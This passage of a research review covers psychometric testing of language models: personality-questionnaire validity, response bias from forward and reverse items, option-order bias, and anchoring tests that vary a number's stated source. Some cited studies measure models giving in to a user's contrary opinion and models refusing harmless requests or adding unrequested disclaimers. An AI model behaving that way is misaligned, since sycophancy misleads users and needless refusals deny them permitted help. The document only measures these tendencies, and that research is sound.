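*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; peer-reviewed version titled *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*) makes the best case for valid personality scores. The study tested 18 models on the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each model answered as 1,250 simulated respondents, created by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the response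 scale. The models rated each item separately, so no answer could influence another.

Serapio-García and colleagues then ran the checks that psychologists expect of a new test. Scores for a trait on a 300-item questionnaire should correlate more strongly with scores for the same trait on a second questionnaire, of 44 items, than with scores for other traits. For GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, the average same-trait correlation was 0.90, about 0.5 higher than the correlations with other traits. The scores also related to outside measures roughly as they do in people, with agreeable characters, for example, scoring low on aggression.

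Finetuning on instructions greatly increased same-trait correlations. The average was 0.00 for the pretrained Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters and 0.82 for the chat version of the same size. The researchers could also set a trait through the prompt, using adjectives such as "silent" or "talkative" at nine levels of intensity. In 11 of 12 models, the questionnaire scores closely followed the requested level, and the requested personality also showed in social media posts that a model wrote.

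These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model's answers to personality items are just noise, but they concern the characters rather than the model itself. A biography might mention gardening, photography and baking pies, and the model has to infer how talkative that person is. If it infers the same thing on both questionnaires, the scores will correlate, and the variable behind them is a property of the implied author, a generative latent variable in the earlier sense. The model's own disposition, if it has one, is the part that stays the same across all 1,250 respondents, so it doesn't affect the correlations.

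A model's answers could also agree because it recognises what the items measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) tested whether models can tell from an item's wording which trait or value it measures. They usually could, with average scores of 0.69 to 0.83 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. The models' answers to established questionnaires clustered tightly by trait or value, but the probabilities they gave to generated text did not.

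Serapio-García and colleagues considered ordinary factor analysis unsuitable for their data, partly because they had reused the same 50 biographies in every combination, but they ran it as an exploratory check. More than 72% of items loaded on the expected factor in the two best models, compared with less than 45% in Mixtral and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) used characters from the same project and focused on the factor structure. The researchers gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with each model playing 100 characters. None of the models reproduced the five clear blocks of items found in human data. The table gives averages for the condition in which the models could see their earlier answers. Cronbach's alpha is a standard measure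 of how consistently a scale's items go together, and values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, each trait separately | CFI, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit. That is possible because alpha depends on the average correlation between items, whatever causes it. Suppose that a scale has 12 items, six of which measure one trait and six a completely unrelated one. If items correlate at 0.6 within each half and at zero between the halves, the average correlation is 0.27 and alpha is

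(12 × 0.27) / (1 + 11 × 0.27) ≈ 0.82

The scale looks reliable even though it measures two different things. Sühr and colleagues therefore argue that a high alpha cannot be interpreted unless the factor model fits.

The human data did not reach the threshold of 0.95 either, and on single traits they fit barely better than GPT-4's. The human figure for all five traits also comes from a different questionnaire. A better comparison uses a more detailed factor model, with three subscales per trait and an extra factor for the tendency to agree. This model fit the human data acceptably or nearly so, but could not be estimated for any of the language models. In a separate test without characters, Sühr and colleagues found that the language models often agreed with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted.

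Münker (2025) found a similar result outside the Big Five in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*. He compared six models with people on a questionnaire about four styles of humour, treating the items as points in a network and looking for clusters. No model's answers clustered into the four styles, while subsamples of the human participants agreed closely with one another.

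A character who merely likes hiking may give the model too little information for the traits to vary much, which would weaken the structure for the same reason as with repeated runs. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, partly avoided this problem by giving 37 models the profiles of real people, taken from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items on organisational change, engagement and performance at work. The models got the direction of many relationships right. But on an overall measure of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81, no better than a purely statistical simulation based on other respondents (0.82). The real answers of the people it was imitating scored 0.89. For 10 of the 37 models, the loadings on the engagement questionnaire resembled the human ones no more than they would if the items had been shuffled.

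These newer models' answers are too coherent. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up on the same survey, the average correlation between items was typically 0.36 in the models' answers, compared with 0.25 among the 100 people whose profiles the models used. The strongest factor typically explained 49% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 33% in those people's. A model seems to turn a profile into a general impression, perhaps of a contented or discontented employee, and then use it to answer most of the items.

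### Models as respondents

Comparing different models tests the trait hypothesis most directly, because any differences belong to the models themselves. But a factor analysis of 60 items requires hundreds of respondents, and few researchers have tested more than a few dozen models.

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered each item 30 times. Averaging over the runs removes most of the random variation and leaves the differences between models. Contreras found five factors, which he called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They appeared in both halves of the data, and most still appeared when he left out any one developer's models. The strict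 confirmatory model fitted badly (CFI = 0.53), so the evidence for the factors depends on this replication.

Contreras then checked whether the factors predicted behaviour. The models wrote 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, the quality people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Only verbosity showed some agreement, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that is compatible with zero. When Contreras replaced the statements models had been asked to agree with by short scenarios about the same tendencies, the models' new ranking was unrelated to the old one. A latent trait should have produced similar rankings in both formats, so the factors probably describe how models have learned to talk about themselves.

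In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for humans. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models in the questionnaire scores. This component appeared across tests of empathy, mindfulness, emotional regulation and personality. Models at one end were more likely to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other end favoured socially desirable answers. When asked to answer as a typical human would, the models disagreed less on many of the items that had separated them.

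The 47.1% figure probably overstates how much the questionnaires share when scored normally. Instead of using the official scoring rules, Plisiecki and colleagues scored each questionnaire along the direction in which the models differed most, which favours any response tendency common to all the questionnaires. The figure is still good evidence that the models differ on a latent variable other than the traits the questionnaires were designed to measure. Some of this shared variation may just be response bias, since *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes most of the variation between models to it.

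### Whether cognitive biases share a factor

None of this directly concerns cognitive bias, because personality items elicit self-descriptions, whereas bias tests compare two answers to a judgement problem. A model could lack a coherent personality and still have a general tendency to take mental shortcuts.

People show little sign of a general tendency toward bias. In *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015) tested whether a single factor of rationality lies behind different biases. They gave 243 undergraduates new scales for seven biases, including anchoring, overconfidence, neglect of base rates and the sunk cost effect. An exploratory analysis produced two factors, but they doubted that these were robust. Bias scores correlated only weakly (below 0.25) with intelligence and thinking style. Most of the reliable variation was specific to each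 bias, and the researchers judged a one-factor account implausible.

The word "reliable" is important here, because noisy tests correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. Bias scores are especially vulnerable, since they are usually differences between two answers. If each answer has a reliability of 0.8, the two have equal variances and they correlate at 0.6, the reliability of their difference is

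(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

Two such scores would correlate at only 0.5 even if the biases behind them were identical. Teovanović and colleagues account for this in their conclusion, since noise can't explain variation that is both reliable and specific to one bias. Researchers studying language models can reduce the problem by repeating measurements.

They don't yet seem to have used this advantage. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a factor analysis of a set of cognitive bias tests across language models. No one appears to have published an analysis using item response theory either. This related method models the probability of a biased answer from the respondent's level of the trait and the characteristics of the item. There is therefore very little evidence on whether a common factor underlies biases in models.

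Two papers offer indirect evidence on whether these biases share a trait. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) factor-analysed ability tests and found that two it describes as measuring cognitive biases loaded on the same factor as mathematical reasoning. But one covers social stereotypes and the other popular misconceptions, so neither resembles a test of anchoring or the conjunction fallacy. *CogBias* (2026) sorted biases into four families and found that two responded to one kind of intervention inside the model and two to another. That hints at more than one mechanism, though a shared response to an intervention doesn't show that biases correlate across models.

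Some of the data for a proper test already exist. Knipper and colleagues scored 45 models on eight biases, which would allow a rough exploratory analysis, although many of the models are different sizes of the same family and so hardly count as independent data points. Malberg and colleagues scored 20 models on 30 biases, but these data are less suitable. With fewer models than biases, some scores must be exact combinations of others, so the partial correlations that the KMO index requires can't be calculated.

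Even a strong common factor in such data could reflect general ability, which differs enormously between language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 12 ability tests. Weak models will make mistakes on most bias tests because they make mistakes on most tasks, and this alone will make bias scores correlate. A researcher would have to include ability tests in the same analysis and check whether the biases still correlate among models of similar ability. If they did, the result would support a latent trait, but not an especially human one, because the biases mostly vary independently in people.

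## Separating a trait from response bias

A common factor can also arise from the way models use an answer scale. An anxiety questionnaire might have twenty statements such as "I worry about things". If one model tends to choose high numbers whatever the statement and another tends to choose low ones, the first will look anxious and the second calm, even though the content of the statements didn't affect their answers. Across a group of such models, the items will correlate strongly and Cronbach's alpha will be high.

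Reverse items, such as "I keep my cool", help distinguish anxiety from a preference for high numbers. Anxiety raises answers to the forward items and lowers answers to the reverse ones, while a preference for high numbers raises both. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff used this contrast to measure how much of the difference between language models comes from response bias.

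### Forward and reverse items

They describe a respondent's answer to one item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait, expressed on the answer scale, and m is the midpoint of that scale. The keying k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The response bias b is positive for a respondent who favours high numbers and negative for one who favours low numbers, and ε is random error.

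Averaging over many items removes most of the error. The respondent's mean answers to the forward items, F, and to the reverse items, R, are then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait has opposite signs in the two lines and the bias has the same sign. Subtracting one line from the other therefore isolates the trait, and adding them isolates the bias:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, two respondents could both average 3.8 on the forward items and so get the same score if only those items were used. The first averages 2.2 on the reverse items, which gives a trait level of 3.8 and a bias of 0. The second averages 3.4 on the reverse items, which gives a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of 0.6.

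The covariance of F and R across respondents reveals whether the trait or the bias varies more:

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The constant 2m doesn't affect a covariance, and the cross terms between θ and b cancel. A negative correlation between F and R therefore means that respondents differ more in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ more in response bias. If the trait and the bias are also independent, as Meyer and colleagues assume, the correlation ρ (rho) gives the share of the variance that is due to bias:

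Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 corresponds to a share of 0, a correlation of 0 to a share of 0.5, and a correlation of +1 to a share of 1.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 finetuned models as one respondent. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The models answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire at temperature 0, with each item in a separate conversation. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait were reverse items. The human answers came from an archive of 20,993 people's responses to the same questionnaire.

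| Trait | Correlation of F and R, models | Correlation of F and R, people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

By the formula above, response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. The correlations also hardly changed when the researchers dropped the reverse items that contained a negation, so trouble with negation doesn't explain the result.

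Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and it was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their bias was about as large as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The correlation between F and R was weaker among them but still positive, though ten models are too few for a firm estimate. The 81–90% figure comes from a panel of mostly small and medium-sized open models, so it may be too high for the strongest current systems.

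These percentages measure differences between models, so they can't prove that no model has a trait. Suppose every model had an agreeableness of 4.5 and they differed only in response bias. Var(θ) would be zero and bias would account for 100% of the variance, however much each model's answers depended on its agreeableness. Developers train their models towards similar standards of conduct, so models could have a real trait and differ little in it. The individual estimates make that explanation less likely for most of the panel, because the models cluster near the midpoint on every trait. A model scores at the midpoint if item content doesn't affect its answers, since F and R are then equal, but so does a model with an average level of the trait.

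### Consistency and the choice of items

After reverse scoring, the average over a whole questionnaire is

score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

where p is the proportion of reverse items. Meyer and colleagues call p the response orthogonality of the instrument, meaning the proportion of items on which the trait and the response bias push answers in opposite directions. At p = 0.5 the bias cancels. The second respondent in the example, with a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of 0.6, scores 3.8 if all the items are forward, 3.5 if a quarter are reversed, 3.2 if half are, and 2.6 if all are. A researcher could thus place the same respondent well above the midpoint or clearly below it by choosing the items.

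Response orthogonality also affects how consistent a questionnaire seems. After reverse scoring, two items with the same keying have a covariance of Var(θ) + Var(b), while a forward and a reverse item have a covariance of Var(θ) − Var(b). If all the items are forward, response bias therefore increases the apparent consistency just as a trait would. On a balanced questionnaire, the bias terms almost cancel. For example, ten balanced items have 20 pairs with the same keying and 25 mixed pairs, so if there is no trait, the average correlation is slightly negative.

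To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 risk-preference instruments, which 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study, to the five personality scales. The 29 instruments ranged from entirely forward to fully balanced. Across them, the correlation between response orthogonality and the average inter-item correlation was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. When all or nearly all the items were forward, the models' average inter-item correlation was 0.61 and their alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would consider good or excellent. On the balanced instruments, the models' inter-item correlation fell to about zero. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on the forward instruments but much more consistent on the balanced ones.

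The pattern held under ten ways of prompting the models, including showing or hiding earlier answers and flipping the answer scale. The correlations ranged from −0.83 to −0.95. Flipping the scale for every item doesn't remove the bias, because all the items are still keyed the same way. Meyer and colleagues suggest flipping it for only half the items, which might separate trait from bias without writing new statements, but they haven't tested this.

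They also calculated two profiles for each model, one from the forward items and one from the reverse items. The two should match if a respondent has no response bias. The average bias across instruments was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. The human figure is hard to match because averaging over many people cancels individual biases that go in opposite directions. Still, the gaps between a model's two profiles were often large enough to change how one would describe the model.

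### Choices between gambles

Twenty-one of the risk instruments are questionnaires. The other three are behavioural tasks, including choices between gambles, and most resemble the tests of cognitive bias in earlier sections. The logic of reverse items also applies to these tasks. Suppose the riskier gamble is option B in one problem and option A in the next. A respondent who likes risk will choose B and then A, while one who favours the label B, or whichever option comes second, will choose B both times.

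The behavioural tasks followed the same pattern as the questionnaires, and on one of them alpha was −0.52. The gap between forward and reverse profiles was also wider for the risk instruments as a whole (0.51) than for the personality scales (0.30). Meyer and colleagues think this may be because training data contain more material about personality tests. They conclude that switching from self-reports to behavioural tasks doesn't avoid response bias.

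Three tasks are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and one of them, Decisions from Description, cannot distinguish a preference for a label from a human-like cognitive bias. In that task, the position of the risky option changed only when the problems switched between gains and losses. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, which is one of the best-known biases Kahneman and Tversky described. If the safe option is A for gains and the risky option is A for losses, a respondent with this bias will choose A throughout, and the equations will count the repeated A as response bias.

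Matched treatment and control prompts partly protect against response bias. If a model adds 10 points to every estimate, the difference between its two answers stays the same. Response bias is therefore a smaller threat to the anchoring scores of Malberg and colleagues than to a study that counts how often a model picks the "biased" option, unless that study varies the option's position. The protection fails when the response bias is extreme. A model that always chooses the first option will give the same answer to both prompts, so it will appear to have no cognitive bias.

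### Option order and labels

In multiple-choice questions there is often no high or low end, but a model can still favour a letter or a position. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions concerned basic facts such as a person's sex, health insurance and income. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each option letter, then rearranged the options and measured

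A-bias = P(model chooses "A") − 1 / (number of options)

where the probability is an average over the different orders. A model that chose by content would have an A-bias of zero, because each answer would carry the label A equally often. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, and it was particularly strong in the smaller ones. Finetuning did not remove it.

Averaging a model's answers over different orders of the options cancels the effect of position, much as a balanced questionnaire cancels a preference for high numbers. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the pretrained models gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. Most people say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, but these models gave yes and no about the same probability. The large differences between the pretrained models also disappeared, so those differences had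 come mainly from the order and labels of the options.

Finetuned models did respond to the content of the questions, but their answers remained closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, the most human-like of them, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions. All the models seemed to resemble whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in two collections of opinion surveys. This undermines the common practice of judging whose opinions a model represents by which group its answers resemble. These models are old, and recent ones may do better on such questions, but researchers still need to vary the order of the answer choices.

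The wording of yes/no questions can have similar effects, which are easy to misread. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on classification tasks with legal texts. People tend to agree with statements regardless of content, but Braun concluded that in English the models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement. He based this on comparing the number of "no" answers with the answers to a neutral version that offered two options, such as "valid" and "void".

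The conclusion changes if we treat "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" as a forward and a reverse item. A respondent without response bias who says yes to one should say no to the other, so half of the answers to the pair should be "yes". On these two questions in Braun's English results, four models leaned towards "yes", as people do, with shares between 60% and 65%, while GPT-4o had almost no bias, at 49%. The models rejected the statement more often than in the neutral version, but that is a change in their verdict, not a preference for the word "no".

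### Reproducible profiles

Several recent studies describe the psychological profiles of language models as stable. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova et al., 2026) gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian and found that personality scores changed little between runs and temperatures. The most thorough evidence comes from *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao et al., 2026), which gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, seven questionnaires with 157 items in total. Each model completed them five times in English and five in Chinese.

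The results were highly reproducible. A classifier trained on four of the runs identified the model behind the fifth from its answers with 81–83% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy was 78% when the classifier was trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones, and 73% in the opposite direction. Shao and colleagues call these profiles behavioural signatures and don't attribute human traits to the models.

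Stable response bias could explain much of why a model's answers are reproducible and easy to identify. Meyer and colleagues found that the direction and size of a model's bias were stable, especially within one type of instrument, so a classifier could recognise a model by its bias alone. Reproducibility across items is harder to explain, because a fixed preference for high numbers can't account for a model agreeing with some statements and rejecting others. But most of the models in the study endorsed fairness and rejected cruelty. A model that shares this pattern and adds its own response bias will give reproducible answers and be easy to identify, even if it doesn't differ from the other models in any trait.

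Shao and colleagues reverse-scored items where a questionnaire required it but did not report forward and reverse items separately. The models differed most in support for group dominance and opposition to equality. The questionnaire for these attitudes has as many reverse items as forward ones, so a simple preference for high or low numbers should cancel out and not explain the differences. Kimi-K2 scored highest on both. That might be a real difference in attitude, but a model whose answers depended less on the content would also score highest, because it would score near the midpoint while the others scored near the bottom. The researchers have published the raw answers, so someone could check by calculating θ and b for each model.

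Their study also suggests another interpretation of the response bias. The instructions allowed a model to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. After up to five attempts, 13% of items still had no valid answer. The proportion was 27% for emotional stability but under 4% for dominance and cruelty. Meyer and colleagues required a number for every item. A model that treats neither "I worry about things" nor "I keep my cool" as true of itself might give both a low number. This would count as a bias towards low numbers in the equations, even though the answers depended on the items' content. This can't be the full explanation, because other models tended to give high numbers, and choosing between lotteries has little to do with feelings.

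Stable differences beyond response bias do seem to exist. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral they are. Each model rated each word five times, for a total of about 75 million ratings. The researchers divided each rating into parts:

rating = overall mean + word + model + (word × model) + error

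The word term captures what the models agree on, and the model term captures response bias, a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The word-by-model term captures one model's reaction to a particular word that the others don't share. It accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with a gender. A model's unusual ratings on 13 of the qualities also helped predict its unusual ratings on the remaining one, and did so better than other models' ratings.

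That is good evidence of individual differences, though some of the 16.9% could come from a different response habit. The model term removes only a constant shift. If a model avoids the ends of the scale, its ratings will be too low for some words and too high for others, and these deviations end up in the combined term. The rest may also be many small peculiarities without a shared cause. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences affect anything a model does outside the rating task. They make a similar point about *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), in which a classifier identified a text's source model with 97% accuracy, mainly from characteristic phrases and formatting.

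### Self-reports and behaviour

A trait should affect what a respondent does as well as how it describes itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 finetuned models with their behaviour in five kinds of task. To measure risk-taking, they described a card game in which each further card could bring a gain or a large loss. To measure sycophancy, they asked for a judgement on a moral dilemma, then repeated the question with a user's contrary opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer to agree. The other tasks concerned social stereotypes and two aspects of honesty.

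Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Larger models matched the human direction more often, in 64% of associations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only the Qwen3-235B result was reliably above chance.

The associations for individual models are a weak test of whether a model has a trait. Han and colleagues calculated them from repeated runs of the same model, with slightly different system prompts and temperatures. A stable trait would hardly vary between these runs, so the associations could not reveal it. The repeated GPT runs in *Cognitive phantoms* have the same problem.

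Comparisons between models avoid this problem, and they also find little connection between self-reports and behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into realistic scenarios and tested 25 models on both. How strongly a model endorsed the statements for a trait often failed to predict how it ranked on that trait in the scenarios. Contreras found almost no relation between self-reports and human ratings of behaviour. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at only 0.18 with human ratings but at 0.53 with language models' ratings, so a researcher who relied on the automated ratings might have concluded that the questionnaire was valid.

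Han and colleagues also instructed the models to adopt an agreeable personality. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but the models deferred to the user's opinion only slightly more often, if at all, depending on the wording of the instruction. Instructing the models to be self-disciplined likewise changed their questionnaire answers but had no clear effect on their risk-taking in the card game. Serapio-García and colleagues had found that a requested personality showed in the social media posts a model wrote, so a persona may influence a model's writing style more readily than its decisions.

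## Testing whether a model treats an anchor as evidence

A generative latent variable could explain anchoring, but response bias can't easily do so because it affects the answers after both anchors. In ordinary text, a figure that comes just before a question is often close to the answer. A model trained on such text may learn to move its estimates towards numbers in the prompt, and to move them further when the source of the number seems to know the answer. The latent variable is whether the source knows the answer. An experimenter can change the evidence about this variable by describing the source differently, while keeping the number and the question the same.

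### What the explanation predicts

Suppose a model estimates a quantity at 100 when the prompt contains no anchor. The experimenter uses a high anchor of 150, which is 1.5 times the estimate, and a low anchor of 66.7, which is the estimate divided by 1.5. If the source is reliable, the model gives the anchor a weight of 0.8 and its own estimate a weight of 0.2. If the source is random, the anchor gets no weight. Writing r for the probability that the source is reliable and w for the weight a reliable source deserves, the expected estimate is

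ln(estimate) = ln(100) + r × w × [ln(anchor) − ln(100)]

The logarithms turn ratios into distances, so both anchors are equally far from 100. The anchoring index is the distance between the two estimates divided by the distance between the two anchors:

AI = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels the unanchored estimate and gives AI = r × w.

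If the prompt doesn't describe the source and the model assigns equal probability to a reliable source and a random one, r is 0.5 and the index is 0.4. The estimates are then about 118 and 85. Calling the source reliable raises r to 1 and the index to 0.8, with estimates of 138 and 72. Calling it random lowers both r and the index to 0, and both estimates are 100. A model that instead moves 40% of the way towards any nearby number will answer about 118 and 85 in all three cases.

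| What the model does | Source not described | Source called reliable | Source called random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers whether the source is reliable | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Moves towards any number | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Knows the answer and ignores the anchor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the prompt doesn't describe the anchor's source, as in most anchoring tests, inference and a fixed pull give the same index. In the test by Malberg and colleagues, for example, the number has no stated origin. Telling the two explanations apart requires varying the source. Source selectivity, the index for a reliable source minus the index for a random one, is 0.8 for the model that infers reliability and 0 for the model with a fixed pull.

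The 0.4 in the table is an average over many runs. If the model samples its answers from the weighted sum described at the start of the report, then after the high anchor about half will be near 138 and half near 100. A fixed pull should instead produce answers clustered around 118. At temperature 0, a single run can show an index of 0 or 0.8 even though the average is 0.4.

The weight w should depend on how much the model knows. The standard rule for combining two uncertain estimates is

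w = σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₛ²)

where σₘ (sigma) is the model's own uncertainty and σₛ is the typical error of a reliable source, both as standard deviations on the logarithmic scale. A model that is twice as uncertain as the source should use a weight of 4/5, which is where the 0.8 in the example could come from. If it is half as uncertain as the source, the weight falls to 0.2, and if it is certain of the answer, the weight is 0.

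The model should also move a smaller fraction of the way toward an extreme anchor, because the number itself is evidence about whether its source is reliable. Suppose a reliable source gives a figure close to 150 in 20% of cases and a figure close to 1,500 in 1%, while a random generator produces each in 10%. If reliable and random sources are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the source is reliable is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, for an anchor of 150 and 9% for an anchor of 1,500. If w is 0.8, the model should move about 53% of the way to the moderate anchor and 7% of the way to the extreme one.

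### Identical numbers from two sources

Two recent projects separate anchors that could be informative from those that could not. AnchorBench, a benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues (2026), compares plausible anchors with irrelevant ones across several prompt pathways. A model that infers how reliable an anchor is should move its estimate further towards the plausible ones. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, keeps the number constant and changes its source.

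Jhang used 50 factual questions with numerical answers, 30 from the dataset behind Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, and 20 new ones. The anchors were the true answer multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. In one pair of prompts, Jhang presented the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and the model had to say whether the answer was higher or lower. The other pair presented the same number as coming from a "reliable reference source". A fifth prompt had no anchor. The model saw each prompt in a separate conversation and gave a single number.

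The experiment covered five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The table also shows how often each model could already answer correctly, based on 20 unanchored estimates for ten pilot questions.

| Model | Answers already known | Index, random source | Index, reliable source | Source selectivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
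| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 | −0.37 | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

(Because of rounding and one missing answer, selectivity is not always exactly the difference between the two indices.)

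GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 behaved much as the reliability explanation predicts. A random number had almost no effect on their answers, while the same number from a reliable source moved their answers nearly halfway towards it. A fixed pull towards any number, whatever its source, can't produce that difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a weaker version of the pattern at low effort and didn't show it at high effort.

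The figures for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b are too imprecise to support either explanation. For random numbers, the 95% interval for Qwen3-8B's index runs from about −0.2 to 2.2, so its value of 0.95 is weak evidence of extreme anchoring. The two anchors differ only by a factor of 2.25, so a wild guess can greatly change a question's index. If a model answers 1,000 after the high anchor and 10 after the low one, that question has an index of 5.7 and adds 0.11 to the average over all 50 questions. Jhang's main analysis used one answer per prompt, so it did not reduce this noise by averaging over runs.

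None of the selectivity results comes from a confirmatory test. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis rules before the main data collection, including a rule that removed tests from the confirmatory list if the pilot suggested they would be uninformative. This rule removed all the anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings because these models could already answer too many of the questions. It removed the selectivity test for Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b because the test was unlikely to detect an effect of the size Jhang cared about. Qwen3-8B served only as a descriptive comparison. The intervals in the table are not corrected for the study's many comparisons. The study is a single-author preprint, and Jhang could not fully observe the system prompts and sampling settings of the interfaces used to run the commercial models. The selectivity of GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5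 is large enough that it would probably remain credible even if the intervals were considerably wider, but someone else should repeat the experiment, preferably with more obscure questions and several runs per prompt.

### Models that already know the answer

A model that can recall a mountain's height doesn't need either source. Its index will be zero for both, so its selectivity will also be zero, whether or not it can judge how reliable a source is. This could explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no selectivity at high effort. It may also explain some of the reports that newer models anchor less. Jhang reports that Huang and colleagues tested 11 models and found less anchoring in the larger models and in the reasoning models. Better knowledge of the answers would produce that result even if the models were no better at handling irrelevant numbers.

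GPT-6.1 Sol poses the opposite problem, because its answers moved more than expected given how much it knew. If it knew 80% of the answers and ignored the source on those questions, its average index would be at most 0.2, even if it copied the anchor on all the others. The observed index was 0.43, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.56. The same calculation for Sonnet 5.5 gives a maximum of 0.3, against an observed 0.49. Unless the 50 main questions were much more obscure than the ten pilot questions, both models must have moved towards a wrong number on some questions that they could have answered correctly without help.

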